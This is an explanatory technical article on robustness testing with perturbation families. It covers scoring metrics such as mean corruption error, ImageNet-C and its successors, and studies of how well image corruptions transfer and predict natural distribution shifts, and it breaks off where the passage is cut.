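# Hand-built and automatically generated perturbations for testing robustness, and how far they transfer between kinds of data

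## What a perturbation family is and how it is used in testing

Robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. An evaluator alters copies of the inputs, runs the model on the originals and the altered copies, and compares the results. A model can do much worse in use than its score on clean data suggests, because cameras shake, people mistype and sensors fail.

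In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) add impulse noise, a scatter of stray coloured pixels, to a photograph of a frog at five strengths. The weakest damages the picture modestly and the strongest markedly, but the right answer is "frog" both times. Similarly, the question "What is the capital of France?" might become "What is the captial of France?" with one typing error and "Waht is teh captial fo Frnace?" with five, but the answer is still Paris.

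A *perturbation family* is a set of operations together with their allowed severities and the rule for combining them. An *operation* is one kind of change to an input, such as impulse noise or typos, and its *severity* is the strength at which the evaluator applies it, usually on a numbered scale. A *corruption* is an operation that imitates damage, such as noise, fog or compression. *Modalities* are kinds of data, such as images, sound, sensor series, text and code. Some sources use "family" differently. The software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) sorts 68 operations for changing text into eleven "families", and *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the word for a single type of stress, such as typing noise or irrelevant context.

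Severity levels have no common unit. In the code tests in *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), the five levels of the typo operation are error probabilities from 5% to 25%, while the five levels of the newline operation add one to five lines, so level 3 of one is not necessarily as harmful as level 3 of the other. When a language model writes the changes, the result can also miss the requested level. Golsefid therefore measures how much of the character sequence changed and files most tests under the measured level rather than the requested one.

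*Composition* means applying several operations to the same input. Arif and colleagues write a combination as a list of severities θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ), one for each operation, with zero for "off":

$$\pi_\theta(x) = T_n^{\theta_n} \circ \cdots \circ T_1^{\theta_1}(x)$$

The input x goes through operation T₁ first and Tₙ last. Four operations with six levels each give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. The order also affects the output. Tran's library turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld" if it capitalises the words and then merges them, but into "Helloworld" if it merges them first. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of text operations to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. Accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and swapping the order changed the results.

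All of this assumes that the operation is *label-preserving*, meaning it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues use a practical rule that the change may neither alter the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples for each pairing of benchmark and operation, and three experts labelled a smaller sample for the riskiest operations. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Golsefid's material needed more filtering. A language model wrote 5,673 candidate variants of school maths problems, and 1,200 of them failed at least one automatic check.

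Automatic checks can be wrong. In one of Tran's examples, a model rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge, another language model, marked the meaning as the same. Whether an operation preserves the label also depends on the task and the severity. An image of a frog keeps its label when mirrored, but mirroring a road sign with an arrow on it can change the sign's meaning, and enough noise makes even the frog unrecognisable.

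Including operations that change the correct answer distorts an average. Golsefid deliberately includes unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to refuse. Overall accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 0.98 on clean problems to 0.65 at level 5, but that level contains the questions with impossible premises, which the model almost always answers with a number. Its accuracy barely declines on the paraphrases, typing noise and formatting changes.

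A separate property, *fidelity*, is how closely a perturbed input resembles the original under a stated measure. Deleting "not" from a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. Conversely, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that a slightly rotated image looks the same to a person but can be far from the original in pixel values.

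### How evaluators score the results

The simplest score is the *accuracy drop*:

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{perturbed}}$$

The drop in a model's score under perturbation can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of its score on unperturbed data. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 20 points, or 25% of its original score. Papers on code generation often report the relative drop, as *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) does. Romanou and colleagues measured the drop in points from the most damaging word-level operation on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The average drop was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning.

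A perturbation can change many answers even when the drop in accuracy is near zero. Tran swapped commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", in science questions. Mean accuracy hardly moved on any of the models, but around fifty answers changed on each because the swaps made some correct answers wrong and happened to fix others.

The *label flip probability* picks up such changes. It is the share of perturbed copies on which the prediction differs from the model's own prediction on the clean input:

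$$\text{FP}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[f(c(x,\theta_k)) \neq f(x)\right]$$

In the formula, f is the model, c(x, θₖ) is the k-th perturbed copy of x, and the bracket equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. If three of ten blurred copies get a new prediction, the score is 0.3; the evaluator then averages over all inputs. The formula does not use correct answers, so the score needs no labels, which is its main advantage where labelling is expensive. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, computed it for models that match images to text descriptions and found that higher scores went with lower accuracy, with correlations from −0.75 to −1.00 across models and domains. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every input has a flip probability of 0, so a low flip probability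 is a good sign only if the model is already known to be accurate on clean data.

Both scores so far are averages. The *worst-case* score credits the model with an input only if it is right under every member of the family Θ:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\pi_\theta(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Here m is the number of inputs and yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image, and tried a grid of 775 settings on each picture. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 93% to 3% on the small images of CIFAR10.

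For text, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on eleven phrasings of each request and estimated how often their replies would beat a reference model's. Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, scored 32% on the original wording, 29% on average across the phrasings, and 9% on the worst phrasing of each request. Code researchers do the same with perturbed versions of programming problems. For example, *CodeFort* (2024) reports a worst-case pass rate from the benchmark *ReCode* (2022).

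A worst-case score can be either a model's accuracy under the single most damaging operation or the share of images it gets right under every perturbation in the family. Suppose that blur makes a model fail on 20 of 100 images and noise makes it fail on a different 20. If the family contains only these two operations and the model gets every other case right, it scores 80% on the first measure and 60% on the second. Romanou and colleagues report the first measure, and Engstrom and colleagues report the second. Enlarging the family can lower the second score but never raise it, so two such scores are comparable only if they come from the same family. The second score also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for damaging perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the model's gradient, the usual way to find damaging pixel changes, often missed harmful rotations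 that a plain grid search found.

Image researchers most often quote the *mean corruption error* (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C, their set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Some corruptions are harder than others; fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. They therefore divide the model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error on the same corruption and then average the ratios:

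$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{s} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

C is the set of corruptions, s runs over the severities, and E is the error rate. Suppose a model's error rates, averaged over severities, are 60% under fog and 30% under brightness changes, and the baseline's are 80% and 60%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.50, so the mCE is (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 62.5%. A lower mCE is better, and 100% means the model is on average as bad as the baseline.

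An mCE therefore means little without its baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and remark that "any baseline will do". Koddenbrock and colleagues divide by the errors of a version of CLIP, a much stronger model, so their figures are not comparable with the older ones. Even figures that share the AlexNet baseline may not be directly comparable, because *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

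A model can also get a good mCE because it classifies clean images more accurately. The *relative* mCE corrects for this by subtracting each model's clean error before dividing. Say the model above makes 20% errors on clean images and the baseline makes 50%. The ratios become (60 − 20)/(80 − 50) = 1.33 and (30 − 20)/(60 − 50) = 1.00, which average to about 117%. The model makes fewer errors than the baseline on both clean and corrupted images, but its error rate rises more on average when the images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier than AlexNet, which had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. They concluded that robustness itself had hardly changed since AlexNet.

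Averaging over severities also hides how accuracy declines as severity increases. Golsefid instead reports the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on unperturbed inputs. When irrelevant sentences are added, GPT-4o-mini falls below that threshold at level 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't at any level tested.

### Who chooses the perturbations

In a *hand-built* family, people choose the operations, their strengths and how to combine them. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen corruptions one at a time, each at five severities.

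In a *searched* family people still write the operations, but an algorithm chooses the combination or the strengths. TESTNAV works this way. Arif and colleagues supply four operations for each modality, and an evolutionary algorithm looks among the 1,296 combinations for those that hurt the model most while keeping the input close to the original. (AutoAugment, the best-known search of this kind, chooses operations for training.)

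In a *generated* family, a trained network or a language model produces the operations. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a study of how to distribute queries among language models, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rewrite each query. The researchers wrote the instructions, and the model wrote ten versions of each query at each of five levels, from typos through paraphrase to rambling. The researchers then kept five distinct versions per level. Viewmaker networks automate more of the process by learning to produce the perturbation directly.

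Labels in the literature do not always match this division. Koddenbrock and colleagues say that a language model "generates" their corruptions, but GPT-4o only picks them from a fixed list that people wrote, so the family counts as searched under the definitions above.

### Testing, averaging and training

The same perturbation, such as a rotation or a typo, can serve three purposes, and Engstrom and colleagues used rotations and shifts for all three. The first was testing, with the grid search described above. They also tried *test-time augmentation*, which combines a model's predictions over several perturbed copies of one input. They had the model label a handful of randomly rotated and shifted copies, and used the most common label as the prediction. This doesn't change the trained model, but it makes each prediction slower.

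The third use is *augmentation*, perturbing the training data to improve the model. An *augmentation policy* is the rule that says which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. Adding random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet model's training data raised its worst-case accuracy only from 31% to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues did better by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and voting at test time, and their best model reached 56%. A related use is *contrastive pretraining*, in which a model learns without labels by giving two perturbed copies of the same input similar internal representations.

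Much of the evidence on whether perturbations transfer between modalities comes from training. Researchers take an operation that helped with photographs, train on sound or text with a version of it, and see whether accuracy improves. But a good training augmentation is not necessarily a valid test. Random cropping is standard in image training, and occasionally a crop removes the labelled object entirely. In training, thousands of better examples outweigh the bad one, but in a test, the model's failure to recognize the missing object would count as an error. An augmentation can also help in training without resembling the data the model will meet in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding photographs repainted in artistic styles to the training data cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

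Problems also arise when test perturbations are used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the score would then overstate a model's robustness to corruptions it has not seen. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning. *CodeFort* uses perturbations from ReCode for both training and testing, so its gains show robustness to familiar kinds of change but may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

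Perturbing data for training is easy to confuse with perturbing it for testing, even while designing a test. Koddenbrock and colleagues wanted corruptions that imitate real conditions in fields such as driving and medicine, but they prompted GPT-4o as an expert in data augmentation and asked it for augmentation recommendations. For face images, it recommended horizontal flipping as "a simple yet effective way to increase dataset diversity". That is a reason to train on mirrored faces, but it doesn't indicate whether a deployed system will encounter them.

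## How hand-built image corruption sets are made, and what they miss

### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by listing common ways photographs are degraded and writing code to imitate each one. The list has fifteen corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Dim light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
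| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local stretching, low resolution, file compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. Real damage varies even at a fixed strength, so they added randomness where they could. For example, every foggy image has its own fog pattern.

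The corruption strengths were chosen by hand, without matching difficulty across corruptions, and the damage ranges from "negligible to pulverizing". The mean corruption error (mCE) compensates for some of the difference in difficulty. The top level, severity 5, may also be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object.

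They advise against training on the test corruptions but allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they supply one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and a change in colour saturation.

### Adding scene depth

The ImageNet-C operations treat a photograph as a flat grid of pixels. Their motion blur smears a nearby chair and a distant wall equally, although a sideways camera movement would smear the wall less. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built twenty corruptions, most of which account for the scene's geometry.

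Fog is the simplest example. They use a standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

R(x) is the clean image at pixel x, A is the light from the fog, and d(x) is the distance to the object shown at that pixel. The parameter β sets how thick the fog is, and t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.1 per metre, t(x) is 61% for an object 5 metres away but only 5% for one 30 metres away.

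For defocus blur, the program cuts the scene into layers by depth and keeps one region sharp. It blurs each layer by the amount that a simple camera model predicts for its distance from that region, then puts the layers back together. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through them, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and combines the views. Some other corruptions need a full 3D model of the room, which lets the program add a lamp that casts shadows or find a viewpoint from which a plant hides part of the fridge.

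Kar and colleagues set severities more systematically than Hendrycks and Dietterich did. They used SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local structure. For each level of 2D motion blur, they chose the strength of 3D motion blur that gave the same average SSIM. For corruptions with no 2D counterpart, they chose strengths that gave SSIM values in a similar range. This makes the two sets comparable in visible damage, though not necessarily in difficulty for a model.

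Most photo collections, including ImageNet, lack depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth. To check this approach, they corrupted 1,280 images using both true and estimated depth, and a model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Errors on their refocused images also had a correlation of 0.80 with errors on images refocused in Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program. Using depth adds a modest amount of computation, raising the time to blur a batch of 128 images from 0.54 to 0.87 seconds.

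Early results with the 3D set also suggested that training on one set of corruptions may not help much with another. Kar and colleagues took a network that estimates surface orientation and trained it further on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Its error fell by about 10% on images with those corruptions, but by only about 3% on images with the 3D ones.

### Whether success carries over to other corruptions

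Researchers who follow the ImageNet-C rules leave the test corruptions out of their training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that training images can still resemble those corruptions. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Colour changes in training gave no benefit, but geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of shifted copies looks like motion blur.

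To study this more generally, they needed a way to measure how much two operations resemble each other. They took a classifier trained with only the default augmentation and used the values in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x), as a description of image x. An operation t then gets a description of its own, namely the average change it makes to those values:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

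In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average covers 100 images. Two operations are close if they shift the classifier's internal representation in a similar way, even if they change quite different pixels.

An augmentation policy produces many different operations, and comparing its average with a corruption's average is a poor way to predict error on that corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training mixture shrank, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error hardly changed until almost no impulse noise was left, probably because networks are good at learning from rare examples.

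They therefore looked only at the closest operation that the policy produces. This is the *minimal sample distance*:

$$\text{MSD} = \min_{1 \le i \le n} \left\lVert f(a_i) - \mu \right\rVert$$

Here a₁ to aₙ are operations drawn at random from the augmentation policy (100,000 of them in the experiments), and μ is the average description of the corruption's random variants. Suppose each description had just two numbers, the corruption was at (6, 2), and three sampled augmentations were at (0, 0), (0, 5) and (6, 1). The average augmentation is at (2, 2), which is 4 away from the corruption, but the minimal sample distance is 1, because the nearest augmentation is at (6, 1).

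To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic image operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, whose subsets give 2⁹ = 512 possible augmentation schemes. They trained models with these schemes and compared each scheme's distance to a corruption with the resulting model's error on that corruption, using the CIFAR-10 version of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). They suspect that the measure captures brightness poorly because brightness already varies so much between ordinary photographs.

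A correlation across schemes could have other causes, but a second experiment directly varied how closely the training operations resembled the test corruptions. It used AugMix, which chains common image operations and blends the results. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix operations and sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions. Training on only about 100 of the closest beat ordinary AugMix by around one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by around five points.

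### A set of dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains part of the success on ImageNet-C, the same models should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a line over the C).

They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. Each had ten severities, all mild enough for people to recognise the picture. They then assembled 100,000 candidate sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities. A set qualified only if the average error of a model trained with default augmentation was within 1% of its average error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, a search for corruptions far from ImageNet-C would probably have picked the harshest ones. They then measured each candidate set's distance from ImageNet-C and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to that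 distance. They settled on this procedure before looking at how any of the special augmentations scored.

The ten selected corruptions include a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, concentric waves, sparkles, and the rippled distortion of light passing through water. The table gives average error rates, not mCE, for ResNet-50 models trained in different ways.

| Training augmentation | What it does to training images | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
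|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | Standard crops and flips | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | Applies operations chosen by a search | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints them in artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | Chains and blends common operations | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | Adds noise that a trained adversary generates | 48.8% | 53.9% |
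| DeepAugment | Distorts them inside another network | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both of the above | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian tie on ImageNet-C, where each is about nine points better than the default. On the new set, AugMix is 5.3 points better than the default and Patch Gaussian only 1.1. Patch Gaussian trains the model on noise, which makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C. Noise also resembles the frosted-glass corruption, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random.

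Adding AugMix to DeepAugment shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It cuts the error by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 2.7 on the new set. Kar and colleagues likewise found that this combination helped much more on ImageNet-C than on their 3D version.

The new corruptions do not seem to be simply harder than the old ones. The default model scored nearly the same on both sets, and in a control with five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, three did better on the new set. Error fell from 55.7% to 53.4% for EfficientNet-B0, from 44.5% to 41.1% for a small vision transformer, and from 44.4% to 41.6% for ResNeSt-50. A version of EfficientNet trained with the Noisy Student method stayed level, at 52.1% and 52.2%. Only a large network trained on loosely labelled web photographs got worse, from 38.1% to 39.2%.

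The scores still depend heavily on which ten corruptions were chosen. Every augmentation in the table helps with "blue noise", which scatters dark pixels over the image. Blue noise looks rather like impulse noise to a person, but the two are far apart by the distance measure, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a failure of the measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment would have scored 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for the default, while AugMix would have kept a lead of about three points. So the published averages may well understate how badly some of these methods transfer.

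Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers need a held-out set of corruptions. They compare augmentations to training data and corruptions to test data. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic operations in several popular augmentation policies and fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C. With so few examples, standard practice in machine learning would be to develop a method on one set of corruptions and do the final test on another. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the first fifteen to serve as the second set. Speckle noise, for instance, is closely related to Gaussian noise.

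Augmentation can still help, because one simple operation can protect a model against many corruptions that resemble it. Adding unrelated operations to a policy reduces accuracy only slightly, so a broad policy is more likely to cover a corruption that nobody anticipated. This is consistent with AugMix's better results.

### How current models score

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are older models trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Newer models are often trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how models cope with unfamiliar damage. The overlap with the test corruptions that Mintun and colleagues found in augmentation policies now exists in the training data, where it is much harder to remove.

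Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with patches from other images. They used a standard measure of the distance between image collections and found that ImageNet-C is about 40 from the web collection LAION, while their own set is about 70. They also compared models on versions of both sets with only 16 broad categories. The models' scores varied widely on the new set but levelled off on ImageNet-C.

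Li and colleagues trained one large model on these strong distortions to check whether they had destroyed the objects altogether. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on pasted patches. Much of the information needed for the right answer therefore remains, although the model may have learned to use cues that people would not.

The plateau on ImageNet-C may be partly due to the 16 broad categories, which make the task easier. With all 1,000 categories, strong models still get clearly different scores. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large image model trained without labels, compares it with other leading models. The models' accuracy on clean images ranges from 84.8% to 89.3%, but their ImageNet-C error scores range from 19.6 for DINOv3 to 40.0 for Franca, another model trained without labels. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, is slightly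 more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but has an error score of 30.0 on the corrupted ones.

These results are compatible with the criticism by Li and colleagues. ImageNet-C is still useful for comparing how well models perform on common kinds of damage, and for many uses that is what matters. But a better score can't establish that a model would also handle damage absent from its training data.

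Newer experiments also show limited carry-over. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The training carried over to masks of new shapes and sizes but not to new colours. The same study tested 36 models on six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C, and measured how often a change made a correct answer wrong. The rate ranged from 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model to nearly 50% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

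Some researchers now report results on several corruption sets, as Mintun and colleagues recommended. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives results on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions for small images. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) use ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the 3D set to study vision transformers that discard parts of the image to run faster. Discarding them in later layers instead of evenly across all layers raised accuracy by 0.28 points on clean images, but by 1.17 points at the highest ImageNet-C severity. The advantage also held on the other two sets, so it is unlikely to be specific to the original fifteen corruptions.

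Simple corruptions also still reduce the accuracy of models that combine images with language. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested fourteen models that accept text, images and sound, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Image noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, although the proprietary models did better on clean inputs. The drop varied far more between individual models, and was only 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

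Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 operations to the images in two question-answering tests. Severity level was a poor predictor of how much models' scores fell. On the more visual of the two tests, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down, which is not among the ImageNet-C corruptions, lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded operations did at their highest severity. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points. Some of those losses may not be model errors, because these two operations can change the correct answer to a question about position or colour.

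## Choosing which corruptions to include

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions by judgement. Seven are noises or blurs, so nearly half of the final score depends on a model's performance under those two kinds of damage. None of the fifteen blocks out a solid part of the picture. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different list and ranked the same models differently.

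*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a way to measure how much two corruptions overlap. If training a model on one corruption also makes it more robust to another, the two test much the same thing, and a benchmark that includes both counts it twice.

### The overlapping score

They define a model's robustness to a corruption as the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps:

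$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A model m that gets 80% of clean images right and 40% of foggy ones has a score of 0.5 for fog. To compare corruptions c₁ and c₂, Laugros and colleagues train three copies of the same network. The standard copy sees only clean images. The copy m₁ sees c₁ on half of its training images, and m₂ sees c₂ on half of its own. The *overlapping score* is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

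The first fraction is the gain on c₂ from training on c₁, divided by the gain on c₂ from training on c₂ itself. The second fraction is the same with the corruptions swapped. The score is 1 for two identical corruptions and 0 if training on either one gives no protection against the other.

Suppose the standard model keeps 0.50 of its accuracy under both corruption A and corruption B. Training on A lifts this to 0.90 on A and 0.70 on B. Training on B lifts it to 0.90 on B and 0.60 on A. The score is

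$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.70-0.50}{0.90-0.50} + \frac{0.60-0.50}{0.90-0.50}\right) = \frac{0.50+0.25}{2} = 0.375$$

The average hides the fact that training on A helps with B twice as much as training on B helps with A.

The method needs one trained model per corruption, plus the standard one, rather than one per pair. Scoring all the ImageNet-C pairs on two network designs still meant training thirty models, which took two weeks on one graphics processor using only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two designs gave very similar scores, so the results may not depend much on the choice of network. The distance that Mintun and colleagues use takes far less computation because it needs only one trained classifier, but it measures how similar two corruptions are and doesn't show whether training on one helps with the other.

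Laugros and colleagues found that the ImageNet-C noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlap a lot. To see whether this matters, they split the fifteen corruptions into the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and tested a standard ResNet-50 and four versions trained to resist corruption. They also found two new corruptions that don't overlap with any of the fifteen. "Border" paints a frame of one shade around the image, and "obstruction" paints a square of one shade somewhere on it. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

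| Training | Eight high-overlap corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with the high-overlap group. The difference is largest for ANT, which trains on noise and gained 21 points on that group but only 5 on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance of ImageNet-C, which researchers used to measure progress while developing such methods. Another possible explanation is that noise and blur are easier to train against than fog or a change of contrast. In the last two columns, three of the four "robust" models did worse than the standard one when a frame or a square hid part of the picture, so a good ImageNet-C score does not guarantee even ordinary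 performance on partly hidden objects.

They suggest that benchmark designers add a corruption only if it has no overlap with those already in the set.

### Sorting candidates into categories

The same three researchers loosened this rule in a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). They described each of 40 candidate corruptions by its list of overlapping scores with all the candidates. They then used K-means, a standard clustering method, to group corruptions with similar lists into categories. They increased the number of categories until the lists within a category had an average correlation above 0.5, which happened at six. Five of the six have natural names: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture that would probably split up with more candidates.

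As a check, they measured how much each corruption lowered the accuracy of 21 other models. Across these models, the drops from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different categories.

They then asked which selections best predict robustness to a *natural distribution shift*, a difference between training and test images that nobody made by editing the pictures. They used five collections:

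- ImageNet-V2, which other researchers made by repeating the original ImageNet collection process;
- ObjectNet, with household objects in unusual positions and places;
- ImageNet-R, with paintings, toys and other renditions;
- ImageNet-Sketch, with drawings;
- ImageNet-A, with photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

For each combination of category count and corruptions per category, they drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions. For each set, they correlated the 21 models' average accuracy drops on its corruptions with their drops on each natural collection. The table shows the means over the five collections.

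| Set | Number of corruptions | Mean correlation with natural robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three categories, two from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Four categories, three from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| Six categories, two from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

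Among sets of six corruptions, covering more categories raised the correlation from 0.668 to 0.716, slightly above the correlation for ImageNet-C, which has fifteen corruptions. Adding a second and third corruption from each category raised the set's correlation to 0.748, although the earlier rule would have excluded many of these additions because they overlap.

Balance between categories also matters. Laugros and colleagues started with sets that had two corruptions per category, then swapped some so that a few categories dominated, keeping the size and the number of categories the same. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most unbalanced sets.

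These differences are small for a comparison of 21 models, where a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The study's significance tests show that the correlations differ from zero, but not that 0.748 is reliably higher than 0.702. The consistency of the pattern is better evidence, since at a fixed size, more categories gave a higher correlation on all five natural collections.

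ImageNet-C has a higher correlation than the eighteen-corruption sets on ImageNet-V2 (0.857 against 0.785) and a marginally higher one on ObjectNet (0.807 against 0.796). The advantage of the eighteen-corruption sets over ImageNet-C therefore comes from the drawings, renditions and misclassified photographs.

Laugros and colleagues provide a ready-made set of eighteen corruptions, *ImageNet-Syn2Nat*. They picked it from the 1,000 largest sets because its corruptions overlap least within their categories. Its mean correlation is 0.748, the same as the average for randomly drawn sets of that kind, so selecting for low overlap did not improve prediction.

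### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real conditions

Other researchers had found correlations much weaker than this one of about 0.7. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They argue that most comparisons confuse robustness with general accuracy, the same problem that the relative mCE addresses.

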